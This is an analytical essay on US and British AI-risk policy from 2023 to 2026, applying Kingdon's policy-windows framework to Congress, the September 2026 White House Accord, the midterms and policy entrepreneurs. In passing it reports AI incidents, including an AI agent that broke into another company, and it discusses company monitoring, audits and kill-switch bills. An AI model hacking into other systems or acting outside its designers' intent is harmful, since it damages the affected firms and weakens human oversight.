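By the spring of 2024 a busy official could easily have thought that governments had AI risk under control. The leading companies had promised to test their models, Biden's executive order required them to report the results, and Britain and the United States had set up institutes to run their own tests. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a road map that left legislation to the ordinary committees. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk once, noting that some people at one briefing were very worried about severe harm and others were more optimistic.

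This doesn't show that the existing measures made anyone lose interest, and some senators were dissatisfied with them. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed a federal body to enforce safeguards on the largest models against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Two months later Romney complained that the United States had still taken no regulatory action against these dangers. Biden's order required companies to report on their models but did not forbid them to build anything.

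Failure to act is easier to document. The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, ended without a comprehensive AI law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, said two years of bipartisan work in both chambers had produced little more than recommendations to rely on existing law and keep watching. The big proposals failed, but the group's claim that every AI bill failed is too strong, since Stanford's index counted four that passed in 2024. Romney had predicted the lack of major legislation in June, when he said Congress moved "as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year.

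Kingdon argued that failure discourages people from trying again. That fits Congress as a whole better than it fits the members most involved. In 2023, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that a federal agency license advanced models. By 2026 they were promoting a less demanding bill, under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

Congress also had more outlines than finished proposals. Ted Lieu told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were still gathering information on how to stop AI from giving out instructions for chemical or biological weapons. The industry disagreed about remedies. IBM opposed licensing and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. In June 2024, up to 100 of its executives went to Washington to talk to lawmakers about AI. With few finished proposals and a divided industry, a senator with no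 strong view could reasonably have decided to wait.

The alarm probably faded because nothing terrible happened. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that some warnings then backfired on advocates, who had often used AI-made pathogens to make the danger easy to picture. They usually added caveats, but officials heard the warnings in short meetings and remembered the frightening part. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time added little biological risk, the advocates lost credibility. A year without disaster is almost no evidence about systems that don't exist yet, but officials had expected harm sooner.

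The people in office changed last. Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, Republicans took the Senate from Schumer's party, and Romney retired. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, as the Republican platform had promised, which ended the duty to report large training runs. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under the order and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI.

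These dates suggest that the window closed separately in Congress and in the executive branch. In Congress it had mostly closed by the middle of 2024, when Democrats still held the Senate and the White House, so the election cannot explain that closure. The election did cause the closure in the executive branch, which happened on a single day.

### Whether advocates asked for too much

Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also works at the AI policy think tank KIRA, thinks advocates tried to pass more than the policy window allowed. The window opened before AI had done much serious harm, so advocates proposed rules for future systems. Such rules create paperwork for companies immediately but don't noticeably improve anyone's life in the next few years. This made the rules unpopular and gave opponents a reason to organise.

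Advocates also gained allies who caused them political problems. In Europe, they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole law seemed likely to fail in late 2023, they ended up defending all of it alongside civil society groups whose other demands industry and right-wing parties disliked. The leading developers favoured tests similar to those the advocates wanted, so other critics accused the advocates of helping those companies write their own rules. By the end of 2024, the advocates' opponents knew one another and had practised their arguments.

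Leicht would have put the effort into government institutes instead. These attracted little opposition, and their advice would carry weight once the dangers became more concrete. He accepts that if 2023 was the only chance, this strategy was wrong and advocates should have pushed harder. His argument is also weaker if AI can become very dangerous without causing smaller incidents first. So far, the incidents of 2026 support him on that point, because they revived official interest before any catastrophe.

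However, his remedy could itself help close the window. An institute that can test models but not stop their release may persuade ministers that they have solved the problem, which is Kingdon's first reason for closure. The damage from the early push may also have faded sooner than he feared. In California, opponents of SB 1047 stayed hostile after its author made concessions, yet the state enacted the lighter SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. In Congress, Republicans such as Hawley and Jay Obernolte were sponsoring safety bills by 2026.

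A rival explanation is that any safety agenda, however modest, would have lost to the change of government. Biden's order supports this view, because it required far less than licensing and Trump still revoked it. He might have revoked an even milder order simply because Biden had signed it.

A change of governing party does not end an agenda if the winners want to keep it. In Britain, Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024, four months before the US election also changed the party in power. In December, Leicht thought Labour was mostly keeping the safety commitments that Sunak's government had made. Labour had promised to go further, with binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models.

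An agenda can also weaken without a change of party. In February 2025 the same Labour government, elected in July 2024, declined to sign the Paris declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute, and it still had not introduced the promised bill. The other causes Whittlestone suggested, more urgent business and stronger competition, fit Britain better than a change of government does.

The British case doesn't show whether Leicht is right, because what survived there was mostly an institute and some voluntary promises, as he would expect. The United States allows a closer comparison, because the same new administration ended the duty to report large training runs but kept the American institute under a new name. This suggests that the kind of policy mattered as well as the election. But the institute had another advantage: its tests were useful to officials who cared about national security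 and had no interest in AI safety.

When governments aren't interested in safety, Whittlestone recommended looking for genuine overlaps between safety and their other goals. A government that mainly wants economic growth may still pay for people who can track what AI systems can do. She also recommended preparing proposals for when interest returned, possibly after a stunning new capability or a prominent failure, both of which governments saw in 2026.

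### Why Congress did not act before the midterms

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had seen the summer's incidents and new warnings from the industry, and they had several bipartisan bills to consider. But Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump opposed new rules. Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax". According to Roll Call, several senators said that Republicans hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, although public alarm was near its peak.

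Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, while most of the bills before Congress concerned testing, incident reports or shutdown controls. That lends some support to Leicht, who worried that drastic demands would make modest ones harder to pass. But some people in the industry were also calling for a slower pace, so advocates were not Johnson's only source for the idea.

The people who did want a law could not agree on one. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill they had not yet published. Ted Cruz was helping them and hoped for a committee vote, but doubted that both parties would support the bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, was not part of the talks and objected to overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three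 years, which put off some Democrats and some safety advocates who were otherwise likely supporters.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to avoid these disputes with a bill that would require companies to maintain a "kill switch" under their own control. He planned to seek unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. Everett and Gold report that he thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms, and probably also in the lame duck session between the election and the new Congress.

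Timing made a deal harder in two ways. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed out that the Senate had little time left and other priorities. Democrats who expected to gain seats also had a reason to wait for better terms. After the election, Trahan decided to rewrite the FRONTIER Act with or without Obernolte, which suggests that some Democrats reasoned this way.

### The accord of September 2026

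On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists four layers of control that each company should have. First, the company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should verify that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should verify it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but did not sign.

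Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. Each company could therefore choose a friendly evaluator and an easy test. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

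The accord could relieve pressure on Congress in the way Kingdon described. It responded directly to the summer's incidents, and it gave Republicans worried about AI something to support without opposing Trump. It was close to what Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who had rejected the word "hoax", had asked for two weeks earlier, when he said that regulation should begin with the industry.

But it can't explain why Congress failed to act before the midterms, because the window was already almost shut when the executives met Trump. It also didn't satisfy everyone. In October leading House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases where their AI did things its designers did not intend. A Reuters poll published that month found that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

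Voluntary promises can also be a step towards binding rules. The companies made their commitments in July 2023, and three months later Biden's order turned some of the same ideas into legal duties. The text of the accord allows for laws or regulations based on its measures. If an outside auditor finds serious failures in 2027 and a company ignores them, the accord will have given Congress an argument for legislation.

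### What the new majorities can do

The midterm elections changed the politics stream more than any event since Trump's return to office. Democrats will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, which will let them decide which bills get a hearing and subpoena company executives. Republicans in the outgoing Congress mostly promoted AI development. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), the new majority plans bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm and the electricity costs of data centres.

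Trump is still president and opposes mandatory rules. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats in the new year*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump may still be persuadable because he changes his mind every day. The June order on reviewing frontier models offers some support for this. If Trump doesn't change his mind, Democrats will need many Republican votes. The figures below assume that Democrats hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, that every member votes, and that every Democrat votes in favour.

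| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators seems plausible, given how many have sponsored safety bills, but it would be harder to find 11 senators and 31 representatives willing to defy Trump. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect customers from the costs of data centres. That is more than two-thirds, but it is weak evidence of how senators would vote on loss of control, because the bill concerned energy and they were not voting to override a veto.

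The proposals for the new Congress vary widely in strictness. The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who disable those safeguards. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. The veto favours the milder proposals, because each additional Republican vote is likely to require a concession. It could also lead Democrats to back the stronger ones, since they need not moderate a bill that is certain to fail.

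AI safety will also have to compete with other issues for the majority's time. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. AI companies and policy are one of its ten categories, and others include surveillance, Elon Musk's companies and the chipmaker Nvidia. In late November the Democratic leaders promised to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department after Nvidia reinstated a chief executive who had resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Schumer, who will soon be majority leader, has named data centres' effect on energy costs as a priority.

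Hearings and investigations would keep severe risk on the governmental agenda but would not bind any company. Signé describes Øvald's revision of Kingdon's model, in which an agenda window produces a commitment to act but not yet a finished proposal. Most of what Democrats said about AI in November was a commitment of this kind. They may not have bills that both chambers could pass until well into 2027.

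### Scheduled windows and unscheduled ones

The midterms opened a window on a date everyone knew in advance, although few expected such a large Democratic victory. The Hugging Face breach opened one without warning. *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 2009) used counts of how often issues came up over time to examine how far Canadian governments set their agendas by routine and how far in response to outside events. Advocates can prepare for a scheduled window with a particular bill in mind, but after a shock they must use whatever they have.

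The annual defence bill is the most dependable scheduled window in Congress and has passed every year for more than six decades. Small provisions that would never pass alone can become law as part of it. In 2024 Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs used the House version to require human involvement in any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Nvidia scandal gave members of both parties an opportunity to propose limits on the sale of AI chips to China, and in late 2026 they were trying to add these to the bill before it passed. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea.

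Presidents can veto such bills but dislike doing so. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days, its only override of his first term. Republicans seem willing to defy him if the alternative is no defence bill. They might equally remove an AI provision he disliked before the bill reached him, which would be easier and attract less notice.

Wiblin, a podcast host who wants governments to slow the AI race, suggests using must-pass bills to fund the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also thinks some separate measures might win enough votes from both parties to override a veto, such as better protection of AI models against theft by China, and perhaps protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports to Congress. These are an advocate's guesses, since the bills have no final text and nobody has counted votes on them. He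 doesn't think such measures would be enough, and he expects Congress to pass stronger rules only after another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face breach and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon.

Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, also told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He thinks a law is much more likely than people expect. Mills advises investors and Wiblin is campaigning, so they want different things from the forecast, and their agreement on this point carries some weight.

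A severe shock would change who writes the law as well as how many people support it. Wiblin expects that the typical legislator in the debate would then know much less about AI than those involved today, and that angry voters might welcome measures simply because they hurt AI companies. In those conditions, a ban on superintelligence would be easier to explain than an auditing standard. This is a reason to draft careful bills before a crisis, but also a reason Congress may ignore them when one comes.

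In November a bipartisan group of House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to find out what happened from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, and to advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, but it could help Congress agree sooner on what happened in an incident, which took most of the summer in 2026.

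The two windows in 2026 were badly timed for people who wanted a law. Alarm was strongest between July and September, when the president and the speaker of the House opposed new rules. Democrats take control in January, more than five months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, when the alarm may have weakened. Unless Trump changes his mind or enough Republicans break with him, the next scheduled chance to remove the veto threat is January 2029, when the winner of the November 2028 presidential election takes office.

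## Policy entrepreneurs in each phase

Kingdon expected a policy window to close unused unless someone was ready to connect a proposal to a problem. He called such people policy entrepreneurs. The history of AI risk has many candidates, including the investor who ran Britain's AI taskforce in 2023, the venture capitalists around Donald Trump in 2025 and the head of Anthropic in 2026. To judge how much they influenced their governments, it helps to check what those governments had already decided.

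### How the role differs from similar ones

A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that invests time, money or reputation in getting a proposal adopted. Mintrom (2019), in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, quotes Kingdon's comparison with business founders, who also invest "in the hope of a future return". Policy entrepreneurs can work inside or outside government. Mintrom accepts that an organisation can be one if it consistently trains staff to promote new policies.

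A problem broker tries to convince officials that something must be done, while a policy entrepreneur proposes a particular policy, though one person can do both. *The Multiple Streams Framework and the Problem Broker* (Knaggård, 2015) bases this distinction partly on a study of climate policy, in which some scientists argued that governments had to act but deliberately recommended no policy. Their definition of the problem still helped some policy entrepreneurs and hindered others.

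| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entrepreneur | Promotes a particular proposal at some cost or risk | Ted Lieu, with the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Problem broker | Persuades officials that a problem needs action | Signatories of the extinction statement, which named no remedy |
| Lobbyist | Protects an employer's or client's interests, often by blocking change | IBM executives opposing licensing in 2023 |
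| Expert adviser | Tells officials what the evidence shows and leaves the choice to them | Writers of the International AI Safety Report |

Lobbyists are the hardest to distinguish from policy entrepreneurs. *Interest groups in multiple streams* discusses how interest groups take part in the problem, policy and politics streams, so a person's place in the process doesn't show which of the two they are. Their persistence with a proposal is a better test. A lobbyist will probably drop it when the client's interests change, whereas a committed policy entrepreneur will usually keep looking for a way to get it adopted.

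Policy entrepreneurs frame a problem so that their proposal looks like the natural answer. Witnesses before the House China committee, for example, presented loss of control as a security issue. Entrepreneurs also build coalitions of people with different skills. Mintrom describes a Minnesota team promoting school choice in which outsiders supplied the ideas and experienced legislators knew the procedures. They also prepare proposals in advance. Thomas Kalil, who worked in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, advised keeping a growing "toolbox" of solutions for problems that might come up. If one institution rejects a proposal, entrepreneurs can take it to another or attach it to a different problem.

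Mintrom adds leading by example, which means showing on a small scale that an idea works. AI companies can do this more easily than most campaigners, since they can adopt a safety measure themselves before asking a government to require it.

### A field experiment with state legislators

Most advice on framing comes from case studies, but there is one large experiment on AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether legislators respond better to stories or to expert information. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

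Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message paired one of three strategies (a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank) with one of two frames (technological competition or ethics). *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories, one about competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

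Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the background message, and stories raised it by 34%. Suppose 5% of offices responded to the background message. Then 6.4% would respond to expert information and 6.7% to a story. If each strategy went to a third of the offices, the difference would be about seven offices, so Schiff and Schiff reasonably treat the two strategies as equally effective.

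The ethics frame worked as well as the competition frame for members of both parties. Legislatures with more resources responded more, as did states with less experience of AI policy. This makes advocates' work harder, because the legislatures that most need information often lack the staff to read it.

The experiment measured attention, and attention may not lead to support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use. The emails went to lawmakers who already championed the subject, so the trials tested whether a story attracts a likely ally.

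None of the stories Schiff and Schiff describe was about extinction, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. A true story about an innocent man's arrest is also easier to tell than one about losing control of AI in the future. Advocates had no comparable story about severe risk until the Hugging Face breach.

### Advisers, senators and donors in 2023

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". He suggested confining the most advanced research to a highly secure facility. Two months later Rishi Sunak's government made him chair of its taskforce on foundation models.

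When Hogarth was appointed, the taskforce already had its £100 million and Sunak had announced the Bletchley Park summit 11 days earlier, so the appointment can't explain either. His influence is easier to see in how the taskforce used the money. He recruited well-known AI researchers, and the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The secure facility, a more drastic proposal he had made before joining government, was never built.

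Senator Chuck Schumer staked more of his reputation on AI policy than almost anyone in Congress, but for most of 2023 he proposed no specific rule. His forums brought people together to discuss the problem, so he was closer to a problem broker than a policy entrepreneur, though he had unusual power to convene both executives and senators. When his group published its road map in May 2024, its most concrete request was at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development. That would have paid for some safety research but put no limits on developers.

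Sam Altman proposed licensing the most capable models, and he had better access to politicians than most ministers have. In May and June 2023 he toured the world and met several heads of government. *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had also urged EU officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk, so he was promoting regulation in Washington while his company tried to limit it in Brussels. These positions can be consistent if he wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for present products. But by May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. By the test of inconvenience, that looks more like lobbying. His testimony probably helped make severe risk a respectable subject in the Senate, although no government adopted his licensing plan.

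Donors had spent much longer preparing. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to a few research groups and a small circle of private donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 to accelerate advanced AI and turned to its dangers in 2005. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to his lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

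By 2023 the largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that people at the think tank RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

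Helping to draft the order is much better evidence of influence than being quoted in a speech, but it doesn't show that the donor decided what the order contained. RAND has advised the federal government since the 1940s, and many parts of the order came from projects that agencies had already started. Philanthropic money probably mattered most by ensuring that people who understood frontier AI were available when officials needed a text within months. Critics worried that these people might promote their donors' priorities over work on present harms such as discrimination. Defenders could answer that public offices choose their own staff and can ignore their advice.

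Campos and Schiff contrast this elite-led effort with mass movements such as the climate and animal welfare movements. Campos founded an organisation in the field, so the comparison comes from an insider as well as an academic. The contrast suggests why the effort could advance quickly while officials were receptive. When officials lost interest, few voters would punish them for it.

### Competition and narrower goals, 2024 and 2025

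Venture capitalists had begun promoting the opposite view before the window closed. In October 2023, while Biden's staff were finishing the executive order, Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called a form of murder. In July 2024 he and Ben Horowitz, his partner at Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump, partly because they disliked Biden's technology policies. Trump later chose the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, as a White House adviser on AI.

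The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order about a week before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump and five months before Trump chose Sacks. The endorsements and the appointment therefore can't have caused the promise, though Andreessen might have influenced the platform in private.

Sacks and Krishnan had more room to influence the AI action plan that Trump ordered in January 2025. The White House asked the public for ideas and, according to The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy*, received more than 10,000 responses from technology firms, copyright holders, researchers, state governments and others. The order had already set the aim of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance", so the responses could affect how the government pursued that aim but were unlikely to replace it.

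Senator Ted Cruz pursued the same agenda in Congress by promoting a moratorium on state AI laws. After the Senate rejected it, supporters of federal control turned to a friendlier venue, the White House, where Sacks promoted an executive order against state laws. Trump signed it in December 2025. A president can use an order to threaten states with lawsuits or a loss of federal money, but an order can't override their laws as an act of Congress could.

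Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First, advised British governments in both phases. He represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley Park summit. In January 2025 he published a plan for the new Labour government with 50 recommendations, most of them about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. He also recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute. Clifford's opinions may have changed little, but ministers now wanted a plan for growth, and he could supply one. His career suggests that policy can change even when the adviser stays the same.

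Some safety advocates continued their efforts with more modest proposals. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both of California's main bills on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down and to pay for outside audits. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended greater transparency. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

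This is fairly good evidence that the narrower proposal mattered, because both bills had the same author, state and governor. But by the second bill, Newsom had the academics' report to rely on, and Trump's hostility to AI regulation may have made a state law more attractive to a Democratic governor. A drawback of asking for less is that SB 53 lets a company decide much of what its safety plan contains.

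Donors affected which advocates lasted through this period. The Center for AI Policy, which had kept asking Congress for binding rules, wound down in 2025 for lack of money. A policy entrepreneur who depends on a few funders can disappear just before the next policy window opens, even if their proposal would have suited it.

### Insiders, socialists and super PACs in 2026

Employees of AI companies also tried to use the new policy window, and some signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". People who criticise their own industry risk their careers, as Kingdon's definition of a policy entrepreneur requires, and officials may trust them more because they have seen the technology from inside. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the summer's incidents, or from that of a chief executive who used almost the same words.

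Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised OpenAI would match the commitment.

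This was leading by example, and it visibly influenced at least one competitor, though its effect on government is less certain. Amodei also had a commercial interest, because a shared slowdown would keep Anthropic from falling behind if it took more care than its rivals. A senator might therefore want independent advice before adopting the proposal, though Amodei's interest doesn't make it a bad one.

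Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked for much more. Sanders announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September, on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal body had set rules. A company that illegally developed superintelligence could lose the right to do business, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

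On the same day that Sanders and Casar introduced this bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Both bills responded to the summer's incidents. The Sanders and Casar bill includes prison sentences, while the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the standards agency NIST to publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents.

The ban has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it. Sanders may still influence the debate by making strict testing look moderate, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. He could also hurt the milder bills if opponents treat every safety measure as a step towards a ban, much as Speaker Mike Johnson answered calls for regulation by attacking a moratorium. One sign of whether he is helping or hurting those bills would be whether Republicans who denounce the ban start sponsoring testing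 bills or voting against them.

Others put money into elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and has allied super PACs.

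Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the super PACs favouring faster development struggled to turn their money into victories. He links Democratic successes partly to anger about data centres, so the super PACs' poor results are weak evidence that the safety side's money worked.

### Large technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs"

Frontier AI companies have appeared in every phase, sometimes on both sides. A research group in Singapore argues that the largest of them have outgrown the ordinary concept of a policy entrepreneur. In an earlier paper, *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) treated the release of ChatGPT as a focusing event that increased the power of large technology companies. They added a fourth stream, technology, to Kingdon's three. In this stream, these companies develop technology and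 use their control of it mainly to serve their own interests.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, give three features of a super policy entrepreneur. It is prominent in all of Kingdon's streams, so it can help define a problem, supply the remedy and influence the politics. It works at every stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out the policy. It also operates across many policy fields. A large cloud provider, for example, matters to defence, health, schools and banks, whereas an oil company deals mainly with energy and the environment.

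Taeihagh explained part of the mechanism in an August 2026 article by the National University of Singapore, where he works. Governments increasingly use AI in their own operations, and large firms own or control most of the leading models. The economy also depends on them. He attributed roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on AI. A minister who wants that investment to continue has a reason to listen to these firms even if they don't lobby.

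Khanal and colleagues present the super policy entrepreneur as an ideal type, a simplified model that real firms resemble to varying degrees. They accept that institutions and politics limit what the firms can do. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the argument harder to test, because any failure by a firm to get its way can be attributed to those limits. The argument should at least predict that large technology firms usually get what they want when they agree with one another.

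Technology companies often disagree, and Taeihagh concedes that the industry is not a monolith. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two years later, Anthropic and the president of OpenAI were financing opposite sides in the same elections. Neither company is a perfect example of Big Tech, since Taeihagh's examples are giants such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Alibaba. But the giants also have different interests. Nvidia profits from selling chips to almost anyone, while companies that sell access to their own models may gain if a Chinese rival can't buy those chips.

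The moratorium on state laws is a better test because much of the industry preferred a single national standard. The White House and a powerful senator supported it, and it still lost 99 to 1. In the midterms, too, companies and investors could buy unlimited advertising, but they couldn't make AI popular in districts where people were worried about water and electricity bills. A super PAC can still influence politicians without winning many races. A legislator who has watched one spend millions against a colleague may decide to leave AI alone, and election results wouldn't show that.

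Relations with the executive branch also support the argument. The White House Accord of September 2026 let each company choose its own auditor, which was close to the best outcome a company could have wanted. Yet the same administration had blocked the release of Anthropic's models a few months earlier. *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), from the British think tank Common Wealth, describes both closeness and conflict as lasting features of the relationship.

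In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) map the AI industry's efforts to control regulation and the public narrative, and consider the industry's influence outsized. Such a map can show how widely companies intervene, but judging how much difference they make also requires knowing what governments would have done without them.

On the evidence so far, the firms do best when a few officials make a decision that depends on technical knowledge the firms have. They do worse when many legislators have to vote in public, or when citizens can see that a decision would leave them worse off. This influence is narrower than the claimed unprecedented influence over the whole policy process, but it would still cover most decisions about testing frontier models.

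### Whether it would have happened anyway

Historians and journalists usually look for policy entrepreneurs after a policy has changed, and they nearly always find some. Arnold (2021) observes in *Does Entrepreneurship Work?* that policy entrepreneurs often receive credit for major changes, although few large quantitative studies have tested whether they deserve it. Entrepreneurs who fail attract less notice. Hundreds of people have proposed AI laws since 2022, and many were as energetic as those whose proposals advanced. Studying only the successful ones would make energy look more effective than it is.

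A sceptic could argue that individual policy entrepreneurs were replaceable and explain much of this history without them. On this view, some British minister would have set up a body to study AI once ChatGPT had reached a mass audience, and any Republican who won in 2024 might have repealed a Democratic order. After an AI agent broke into another company, someone in Congress was bound to propose a way to switch such systems off.

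Tracing the sequence of decisions can test such claims if the question is precise. One can ask, for example, whether Amodei's essay of 12 September is why the accord signed 17 days later included outside evaluation. It makes little sense to ask whether he "caused" the government's renewed interest in AI risk, which had begun by June.

The White House outlined its framework for frontier AI to a few companies in August. If that outline already included outside evaluators, Amodei's essay can't have been the source of the idea, although he might have suggested it earlier in private. A dated draft in which an official had copied his wording could come close to proving that the essay was the source. The lack of such a draft would prove little, because people also pass on ideas by telephone.

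Most evidence falls between these extremes, and a simple rule shows how much weight to give it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if he had influence ÷ chance of it if he had none)

Similar wording is persuasive evidence of influence when the wording is unusual. The accord resembles the essay in calling for outside evaluation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds that Amodei influenced the accord. If the chance of this resemblance were 60% with his influence and 10% without it, the odds would rise to 6 to 1. But outside evaluation was an old idea by then, and SB 1047 had included audits two years before, so the chance without his influence might be 50%. The odds would then rise only to 1.2 to 1.

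Drafts, calendars and messages would be the most helpful records. Under American law, the public generally can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump's current term means 2034. Congress could learn some of what they contain sooner by asking the companies for their side of the correspondence.

Even a complete record would not fully answer the sceptic, because it can't show who would have stepped in if a particular person had not acted. Comparing many similar places helps. *Understanding Local Fracking Regulation* examines New York municipalities between 2008 and 2012, when local campaigners persuaded hundreds of them to adopt policies against fracking, a method of extracting gas. It combines a survey of the municipalities with an archive of their decisions. Because so many faced the same issue at the same time, a researcher can compare those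 that had an active policy entrepreneur with those that did not.

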